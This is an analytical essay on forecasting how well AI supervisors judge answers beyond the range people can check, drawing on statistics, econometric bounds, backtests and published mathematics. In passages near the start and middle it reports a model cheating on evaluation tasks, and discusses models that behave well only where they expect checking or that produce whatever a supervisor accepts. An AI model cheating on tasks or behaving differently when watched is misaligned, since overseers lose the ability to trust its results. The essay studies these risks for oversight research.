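METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than two quadruplings of task length. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model's limit. METR also notes that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

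METR could calculate the two lower estimates only because it detected the cheating. If a supervisor missed it, every such attempt would count as a success, and the trend could seem to jump upwards just as the solver reached tasks it couldn't do honestly. METR had other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Supervisors may have no such evidence to correct a misleading trend on tasks they can't check.

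### How much a smooth record counts

Each of these breaks is possible, but a long run of smooth results should still make one less likely. Bayesian reasoning can put a number on this. Suppose the chance $b$ of a break is the same at each new level of difficulty, and before seeing any data we consider every value of $b$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. If $n$ levels have passed without a break, the probability that the next $m$ levels also pass without one is

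$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-b)^{n+m}\,db}{\int_0^1 (1-b)^n\,db} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After ten smooth levels, the chance that the next five are also smooth is 11/16, so the chance of a break is 31%. After 50 smooth levels, the chance of a break in the next five would still be 9%.

Supervision data rarely include ten such levels. In the invented example, results at four levels lie on a straight line. The first two determine the line, so only the third and fourth could have departed from it. This gives $n = 2$, and for a target two levels beyond the data, the chance of a break is $1 - 3/5$, or 40%.

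These figures depend on the starting assumption, which is pessimistic because it gives the first level a 50% chance of a break. A prior with density proportional to $(1-b)^8$, which favours rare breaks and gives an average chance of 10% per level, reduces the 31% to 21%. Under that prior, the chance of a break within five levels was only 36% before any data, so the ten smooth levels change the answer much less. A much lower figure would require either far more smooth levels or a separate reason to think that breaks are rare.

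The calculation also assumes that the levels are interchangeable, so that a break is as likely at the eleventh as at the third. This is doubtful, because the data end where people can no longer establish the right answer, and several other things may change at about the same place. Developers run out of reliable labels for training and correcting the supervisor. The tasks may change from short answers to long arguments, and people may bring in a stronger solver.

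Suppose crossing the boundary adds its own 30% chance of a break, on top of the ordinary risk at each level. The chance of getting through the next five levels is $0.69 \times 0.7$, or 48%, so a break is slightly more likely than not. The 30% is invented, but no number of checkable levels without a break can reduce it, because none of them involved crossing the boundary.

A good reply to this worry is that a model's ability in a subject needn't change at the point where people can no longer check its answers. A chemistry question doesn't become harder for a model because the person checking the answer isn't a chemist. According to the elicitation hypothesis, training on easy problems mainly draws out abilities a model already has. If so, there's no obvious reason for this training to stop working at a human limit. The puzzle experiments give this reply some support, because GPT-5.2 failed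 with 15 checkers of each colour and succeeded with 16, a pattern unrelated to what people can check.

The reply is less convincing for problems at the edge of what anyone understands. Models learn largely from human writing, which contains fewer worked solutions to such problems, and from human ratings, which are less reliable for them. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did badly on River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs. But the shortage could matter more for research problems that don't repeat one simple pattern.

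The reply also concerns what a model knows, but the supervision depends on what the model's training rewards. A model that has learned to produce whatever the supervisor accepts could give worse answers beyond the boundary, even if it understands the subject equally well on both sides.

How likely a break is at the boundary therefore depends on why people can't check the problems beyond it. If experts could check any one answer but don't have time to check them all, there is little reason to expect a break exactly there. Developers can also test for one by paying experts to check a random sample of the answers. If no expert could check even one answer, the levels on the two sides may differ in ways that no checkable problem reveals.

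## Assumptions that would justify the extrapolation, and how to test them

When experts cannot check any answers, a forecast of supervision quality depends on assumptions that nobody can confirm directly. The assumption that "the trend continues" is too vague to test. More explicit assumptions make it clear how far a forecast can extend, and some have consequences that people can check on easier problems.

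### Predicting transfer or improving evaluation

Bowkis and colleagues describe the problem in terms of pairs of tasks. The *true task* is what a developer wants a model to do, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. The *training proxy* is a related task that is easier to train for, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that became good at the proxy might have learned a lot about what drives other models' behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, it may only have learned to predict the results of flawed tests. Nobody can settle this by testing the model on the true task, because nobody can evaluate how well it did.

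They see two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict how training on the proxy will affect performance on the true task. Or they could get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps with help from AI models. Better evaluation would let people check more tasks, so they would need to extrapolate less. But they would still need a reason to trust the new method on tasks they couldn't check before, and as with any other supervisor, its record on checkable tasks might not carry over to those.

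Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training on a wider range of verifiable tasks will be enough. Models have become good at writing, which has no clear criteria for success, but people can judge writing well enough to train models on their judgements. Progress in writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about predicting generalisation. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. Similarly, researchers can study how an AI model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can evaluate to tasks they can't. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, and a good result is evidence that training will carry over to level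 3. Carlsmith thinks such experiments can be extremely powerful, even if researchers can see little of what happens inside the model.

The extrapolation is justified only if the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2, and a single success is weak evidence that it does. Carlsmith's goal makes this assumption easier to accept, because he wants AI models that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, not far better. The gap is wider for what he calls conceptual research, where people can't rely on experiments or formal methods and mostly have to think a question through. Results from physics problems at three levels are weak evidence about that kind of work. His plan is to automate experimental research first and use it to run many more studies of generalisation.

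Carlsmith makes an exception for models that deliberately manipulate the evidence. A model that behaves well wherever it expects people to check would pass the test at level 2 even if it behaved badly at level 3. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". People need AI models to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but they can't safely test this by giving a model a real chance to take one.

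Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss errors even without deliberate sabotage, so the disagreement is about both whether models deceive people and how much we can infer about harder tasks from a record on easier ones. How much we can infer depends on what we assume about the steps in between.

### Limiting how fast the trend can change

A modest assumption is that the slope of the trend changes slowly. In the invented example, the supervisor's accuracy falls by five points per level and is 80% at the last checked level. If the slope can change by at most two points from one level to the next, accuracy could fall by three to seven points on the first step beyond the data and by one to nine on the second. The forecast is then 70% ± 6 points two levels out and 60% ± 20 points four levels out. The 50% expected from guessing falls within the second range.

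If the slope can change by at most $M$ points per level, the forecast $h$ levels out can be wrong by up to

$$M + 2M + \dots + hM = M\,\frac{h(h+1)}{2}.$$

| Levels beyond the last check | Straight line | Range if $M = 1$ | Range if $M = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 74–76% | 73–77% |
| 2 | 70% | 67–73% | 64–76% |
| 3 | 65% | 59–71% | 53–77% |
| 4 | 60% | 50–70% | 40–80% |

We can narrow the range by also assuming that accuracy never rises with difficulty. The top of the range four levels out then falls from 80% to 76%, because reaching 80% would require the supervisor to become more accurate over the last two steps. The bottom stays at 40%.

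Bounds like these come from research on the effects of policies. Suppose some US states expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and others don't. Researchers using *difference-in-differences* compare how insurance rates change in the two groups, assuming that the rates would have moved in parallel without the expansion. As *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) explains, they can't check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the expanding states without the expansion. They usually check whether the rates moved in parallel beforehand. The years before the expansion correspond to checkable problems, and the outcomes nobody can observe correspond to supervision quality on uncheckable ones.

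*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the assumption of exactly parallel trends with limits on how far the trends can depart from parallel. One version, a smoothness restriction, limits how much the slope of the difference between the groups can change. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that a limit of zero means extending a straight line, while a larger limit gives an interval that stays valid if the trend bends a little. Another version caps later departures at some multiple of the largest earlier one.

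Following this method, a developer could also report how much the slope would have to change to overturn a decision based on the forecast. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reports a result this way, concluding that Medicaid expansion affected insurance rates unless later departures are allowed to be up to twice as large as any earlier one. In the invented example, accuracy two levels out could fall to chance only if the slope could change by about 6.7 points per level, but a change of one point per level is enough four levels out. Readers can then decide whether such a change is plausible without first agreeing on a value for $M$.

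The choice of restriction can matter as much as the number. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applied both versions to the same data and found that they failed in opposite directions. In the invented data, for example, accuracy falls by exactly five points on every step, so the largest observed change in slope is zero, and so is any multiple of it. A rule based on the largest earlier change would give an interval with no width, even though there are only three steps of data.

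Real measurements are also noisy. With 1,000 problems per level, the estimated change in slope across the last three levels of the example has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a developer couldn't confirm that the slope had changed by less than two points even within the checked range. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 30,000 problems per level.

Perfect measurements wouldn't prove the bound either, because they would cover only the steps up to the last checked level. Researchers would still have to decide how much change to allow beyond that level, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) says this can be challenging for applied researchers. They could use the largest change seen in many other supervision experiments, but those experiments would also be on checkable problems.

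The bound also depends on the difficulty scale. One alternative scale for the invented data counted each quadrupling of solving time beyond 64 minutes as two steps. It gave a forecast of 60% for the two-day problems, which is outside the range of 64% to 76%. Assuming a limit of two points per quadrupling therefore rules out the alternative scale without any evidence against it.

Angrist and Rokkanen (2015), in *Wanna Get Away?*, took another approach to a similar problem. They studied selective schools in Boston that admit applicants with scores above a cutoff. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff shows the effect of attending for those near it, but not for those far from it. They assumed that other information, especially earlier test scores, explains why applicants with higher admission scores do better later. They could test this assumption because, if it holds, the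 admission score should not predict later results among applicants on the same side of the cutoff who are alike in these other respects.

The same idea could apply to supervision. Perhaps accuracy falls on harder problems only because their solutions are longer and have more steps that depend on each other. If so, the supervisor should do equally well on easy and hard problems whose solutions are alike in these ways. Researchers could test this on checkable problems and then use the results to forecast accuracy on uncheckable problems with similar solutions. However, Angrist and Rokkanen could observe later results on both sides of their cutoff, whereas a supervisor's accuracy can be measured only on checkable problems. Uncheckable problems may also have solutions unlike any that have been checked, which would leave nothing to compare them with.

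### Hard checks made of easy ones

We would have a stronger reason to trust a forecast if supervision worked by the same mechanism on checkable problems and harder ones. Suppose that a supervisor checks a proof by comparing each line with the lines before it, and that single lines are no harder to check in a difficult proof than in an easy one. The supervisor's results on short proofs would then predict its results on long ones.

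Explaining the supervisor's errors by proof length gives more testable predictions than fitting a curve. If the explanation is right, adding correct but unnecessary lines should lower the share of correct proofs the supervisor accepts by a predictable amount. A short proof in an advanced subject should also be as easy to check as an equally short one in an elementary subject. If either prediction fails on checkable proofs, the developer can reject the explanation before relying on it.

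Rechecking is another useful test, because it shows whether a supervisor's errors are random enough for repetition to help. A supervisor that wrongly objects to 1% of correct lines accepts only 13% of correct 200-line proofs. Suppose it rechecks every line it objects to, and rejects the proof only if it objects to the same line again. If its mistakes on the two looks are independent, it wrongly objects twice to one line in 10,000 and accepts 98% of the correct proofs. If it makes the same mistakes each time, it still accepts 13%. Rechecking can also make the supervisor miss more real errors. If it catches a real error 90% of the time and the two looks are independent, it would object to that error twice only 81% of the time.

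The mechanism is less plausible when the parts need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one specially made model is to whether the next AI agent will pursue a hidden goal. Experts can disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say we don't yet know how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith has a similar doubt. He thinks a giant team of ordinary crowd workers would be poorly placed to evaluate new work in string theory, even with the task split into many parts, and that string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman work.

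Putting the parts back together can also go wrong, even if people judge each one well. Suppose three checks each miss a serious flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same flaw 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of flaws escape all three because the checks share a false assumption, all three miss a flaw just over 5% of the time, about 50 times as often, although each check still misses 10%. Measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

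Shared errors are likely when copies of one model do all the checks or the same people review them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI agent is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers can be wrong. They add that several results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs for correlation isn't enough. They argue that most methods for splitting up supervision don't handle this problem well.

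### Substitutes for the missing answers

Researchers can test these assumptions only where the ground truth eventually becomes available. They can create such a case with a *backtest*, in which they hide the labels above some checkable level of difficulty, forecast the results there from the lower levels, and compare the forecast with the hidden results. This can test the difficulty scale, the curve and the assumed limit on change together. Existing easy-to-hard experiments did part of this, but they mainly compared training methods, and the researchers did not publish a forecast for the harder levels in advance.

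Another substitute is sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on problems whose answers experts know. Bowman and colleagues describe the full version as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it works. In the outer loop, experts grade the result, and researchers improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without expert grades.

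The outer loop, in which researchers revise a method after each round of grading, can make the method look better than it is. After ten rounds, they may have found a method that suits those tasks, and its last grade no longer shows how well it would do on a first attempt. To check this, they could reserve a new subject for a single final test. Even then, success would show only that non-experts can supervise work that experts already understand.

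Problems that people solve after the forecast come closer to the real situation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research completed after their training data ended. More such research is available for older models, but those models are weaker. First Proof, the set of ten research-level problems, used a similar idea. The people who set the problems had already solved them, and OpenAI writes that at least a couple had been open for years. Such problems can test judgement as well as problem-solving, as the mistaken confidence in one of OpenAI's attempts showed.

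Waiting for solutions introduces selection bias, because people tend to solve the easier open problems first. Suppose a supervisor gives verdicts on answers to 100 open problems. A year later, people have solved 20 of them, and 16 of the supervisor's verdicts on those were right. Its accuracy is 80% on the solved problems, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the 80 unsolved problems.

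### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proofs can be very hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Researchers could have a supervisor judge ordinary written proofs without access to Lean, and use Lean proofs as evidence of which results are true. This would let them test the supervisor on mathematics that few people, or none, have time to follow.

OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts might offer a test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Every result had one in OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances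 in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The remaining 58% are of uncertain quality. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

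These manuscripts could help measure how often a supervisor accepts correct results, but they are of little use for measuring how often it rejects wrong ones. A supervisor that rejected all three withdrawn manuscripts might have caught only one independent mistake. A result without a Lean proof isn't necessarily false, since perhaps nobody has written one yet. The model's failed attempts would be more useful, if OpenAI kept them. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

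The mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would also complicate the grading. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If researchers used the Lean result to grade a supervisor that had read the paper, they might count a valid objection to the paper as a mistake. They should either ask the supervisor only whether the theorem is true, or have people confirm that the written and formal proofs match.

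Researchers could still use the release for a fair test. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs, so researchers could record a supervisor's verdicts on the unformalised results now and score them as the Lean proofs arrive. To get enough wrong answers, they could add false theorems whose negations have Lean proofs, although these false theorems may be easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes.

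Good results would be most informative about other work that people can break into exact steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, notes that exact automatic checks are unavailable for creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks carried out by agents, which can have several valid outcomes. A supervisor could be excellent at finding gaps in proofs but poor at judging whether an experiment matters.

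### A backtest, step by step

A backtest could use ten levels of problems, with everything above level 4 hidden.

1. **Fix the scale.** Sort the problems into levels with a measure that doesn't need the answers, such as experts' estimates of solving time. Record what one level means, because the forecast has to use the same unit beyond the real boundary.

2. **Freeze the models.** Choose the supervisor, solver and prompts using labels from levels 1 to 4 only. The problems should be newer than the models' training data, and someone outside the forecasting team should hold the other labels.

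3. **Choose the curve and the bound.** Publish both before anyone sees results from the hidden levels, along with the results that would count as failure. If researchers try 20 curves afterwards and report the best one, they haven't made a forecast.

4. **Forecast each error rate.** Give separate intervals for the true positive rate (TPR), the true negative rate (TNR) and the solver's success rate. The intervals should allow for sampling error as well as a change in slope.

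5. **Reveal the labels and score the forecasts.** Record how wide each interval was as well as whether it contained the result, since an interval from 0% to 100% is always right. Compare the forecasts with a simple rival, such as assuming that nothing changes after level 4.

6. **Repeat with larger gaps.** Move the cutoff, forecast further ahead, and try other subjects and models.

The table shows invented results for a supervisor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 88% at level 4. The TPR had been falling by five points per level and the TNR by one point. The forecasts allow either slope to change by two points per level, and the number of problems is large enough to ignore sampling error.

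| Hidden level | TPR forecast | TPR result | TNR forecast | TNR result | Balanced accuracy forecast | Balanced accuracy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73–77% | 74% | 85–89% | 86% | 79–83% | 80% |
| 6 | 64–76% | 69% | 80–92% | 77% | 72–84% | 73% |
| 8 | 40–80% | 58% | 64–100% | 58% | 52–90% | 58% |

The forecasts for balanced accuracy all succeed, but the TNR falls below its forecast range at levels 6 and 8, a failure that someone who scored only balanced accuracy would miss. If the solver is right on 20% of the problems at level 6, the central forecasts imply that 56% of the accepted answers are correct, but the true figure is 43%. The TPR forecast at level 8 succeeds, but its range is 40 points wide, so it was unlikely to fail.

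Forecasts across long gaps are the most important to test but allow the fewest tests. If each forecast needs data from at least four levels, ten levels allow five forecasts two levels ahead, three forecasts four levels ahead and only one six levels ahead. These forecasts also share problems and models, so five successes on one set of problems are much weaker evidence than five successes in unrelated subjects.

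### From artificial boundaries to the real one

Even if many such backtests succeed, with narrow intervals and long gaps, applying the method to uncheckable problems requires assuming that the real boundary resembles the artificial ones in every way that affects the supervisor's performance.

There are reasons to doubt this. Hiding labels from researchers doesn't remove what the models learned from people who understood problems at the hidden levels. Whoever chose the hidden problems also knew that they had answers. At the real boundary, there may be no such people to learn from, and a problem may not have a solution.

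Researchers can make the artificial boundary more realistic by using models trained before anyone had solved the hidden problems, and by including some problems without a solution. They could also create the boundary in different ways, with separate tests in which judges have too little time, lack expertise, or have no access to Lean. If the forecasts work equally well in all three, the reason people can't check an answer probably matters less. If they work when judges are short of time but fail when judges lack expertise, the developer has no good reason to trust the forecasts on problems that even experts don't understand.

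The real boundary between checkable and uncheckable problems also moves, so developers should keep a record of their forecasts for problems that are uncheckable today. Better tools or more expert time may make some of those problems checkable, and developers could then test the forecasts at a boundary that wasn't created for testing. But this would again cover only the problems that people had learned to check, which are probably the ones closest to the old boundary.

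For the rest, the best available support is a mechanism that doesn't depend on what people know. The rules for checking a line in a formal proof are the same whether or not anyone understands the whole proof, so there is little reason to expect Lean to become less reliable on proofs that no one understands. A model that judges whether an experiment is relevant learned to do so largely from human writing and ratings, and it may well get worse on questions they don't cover.
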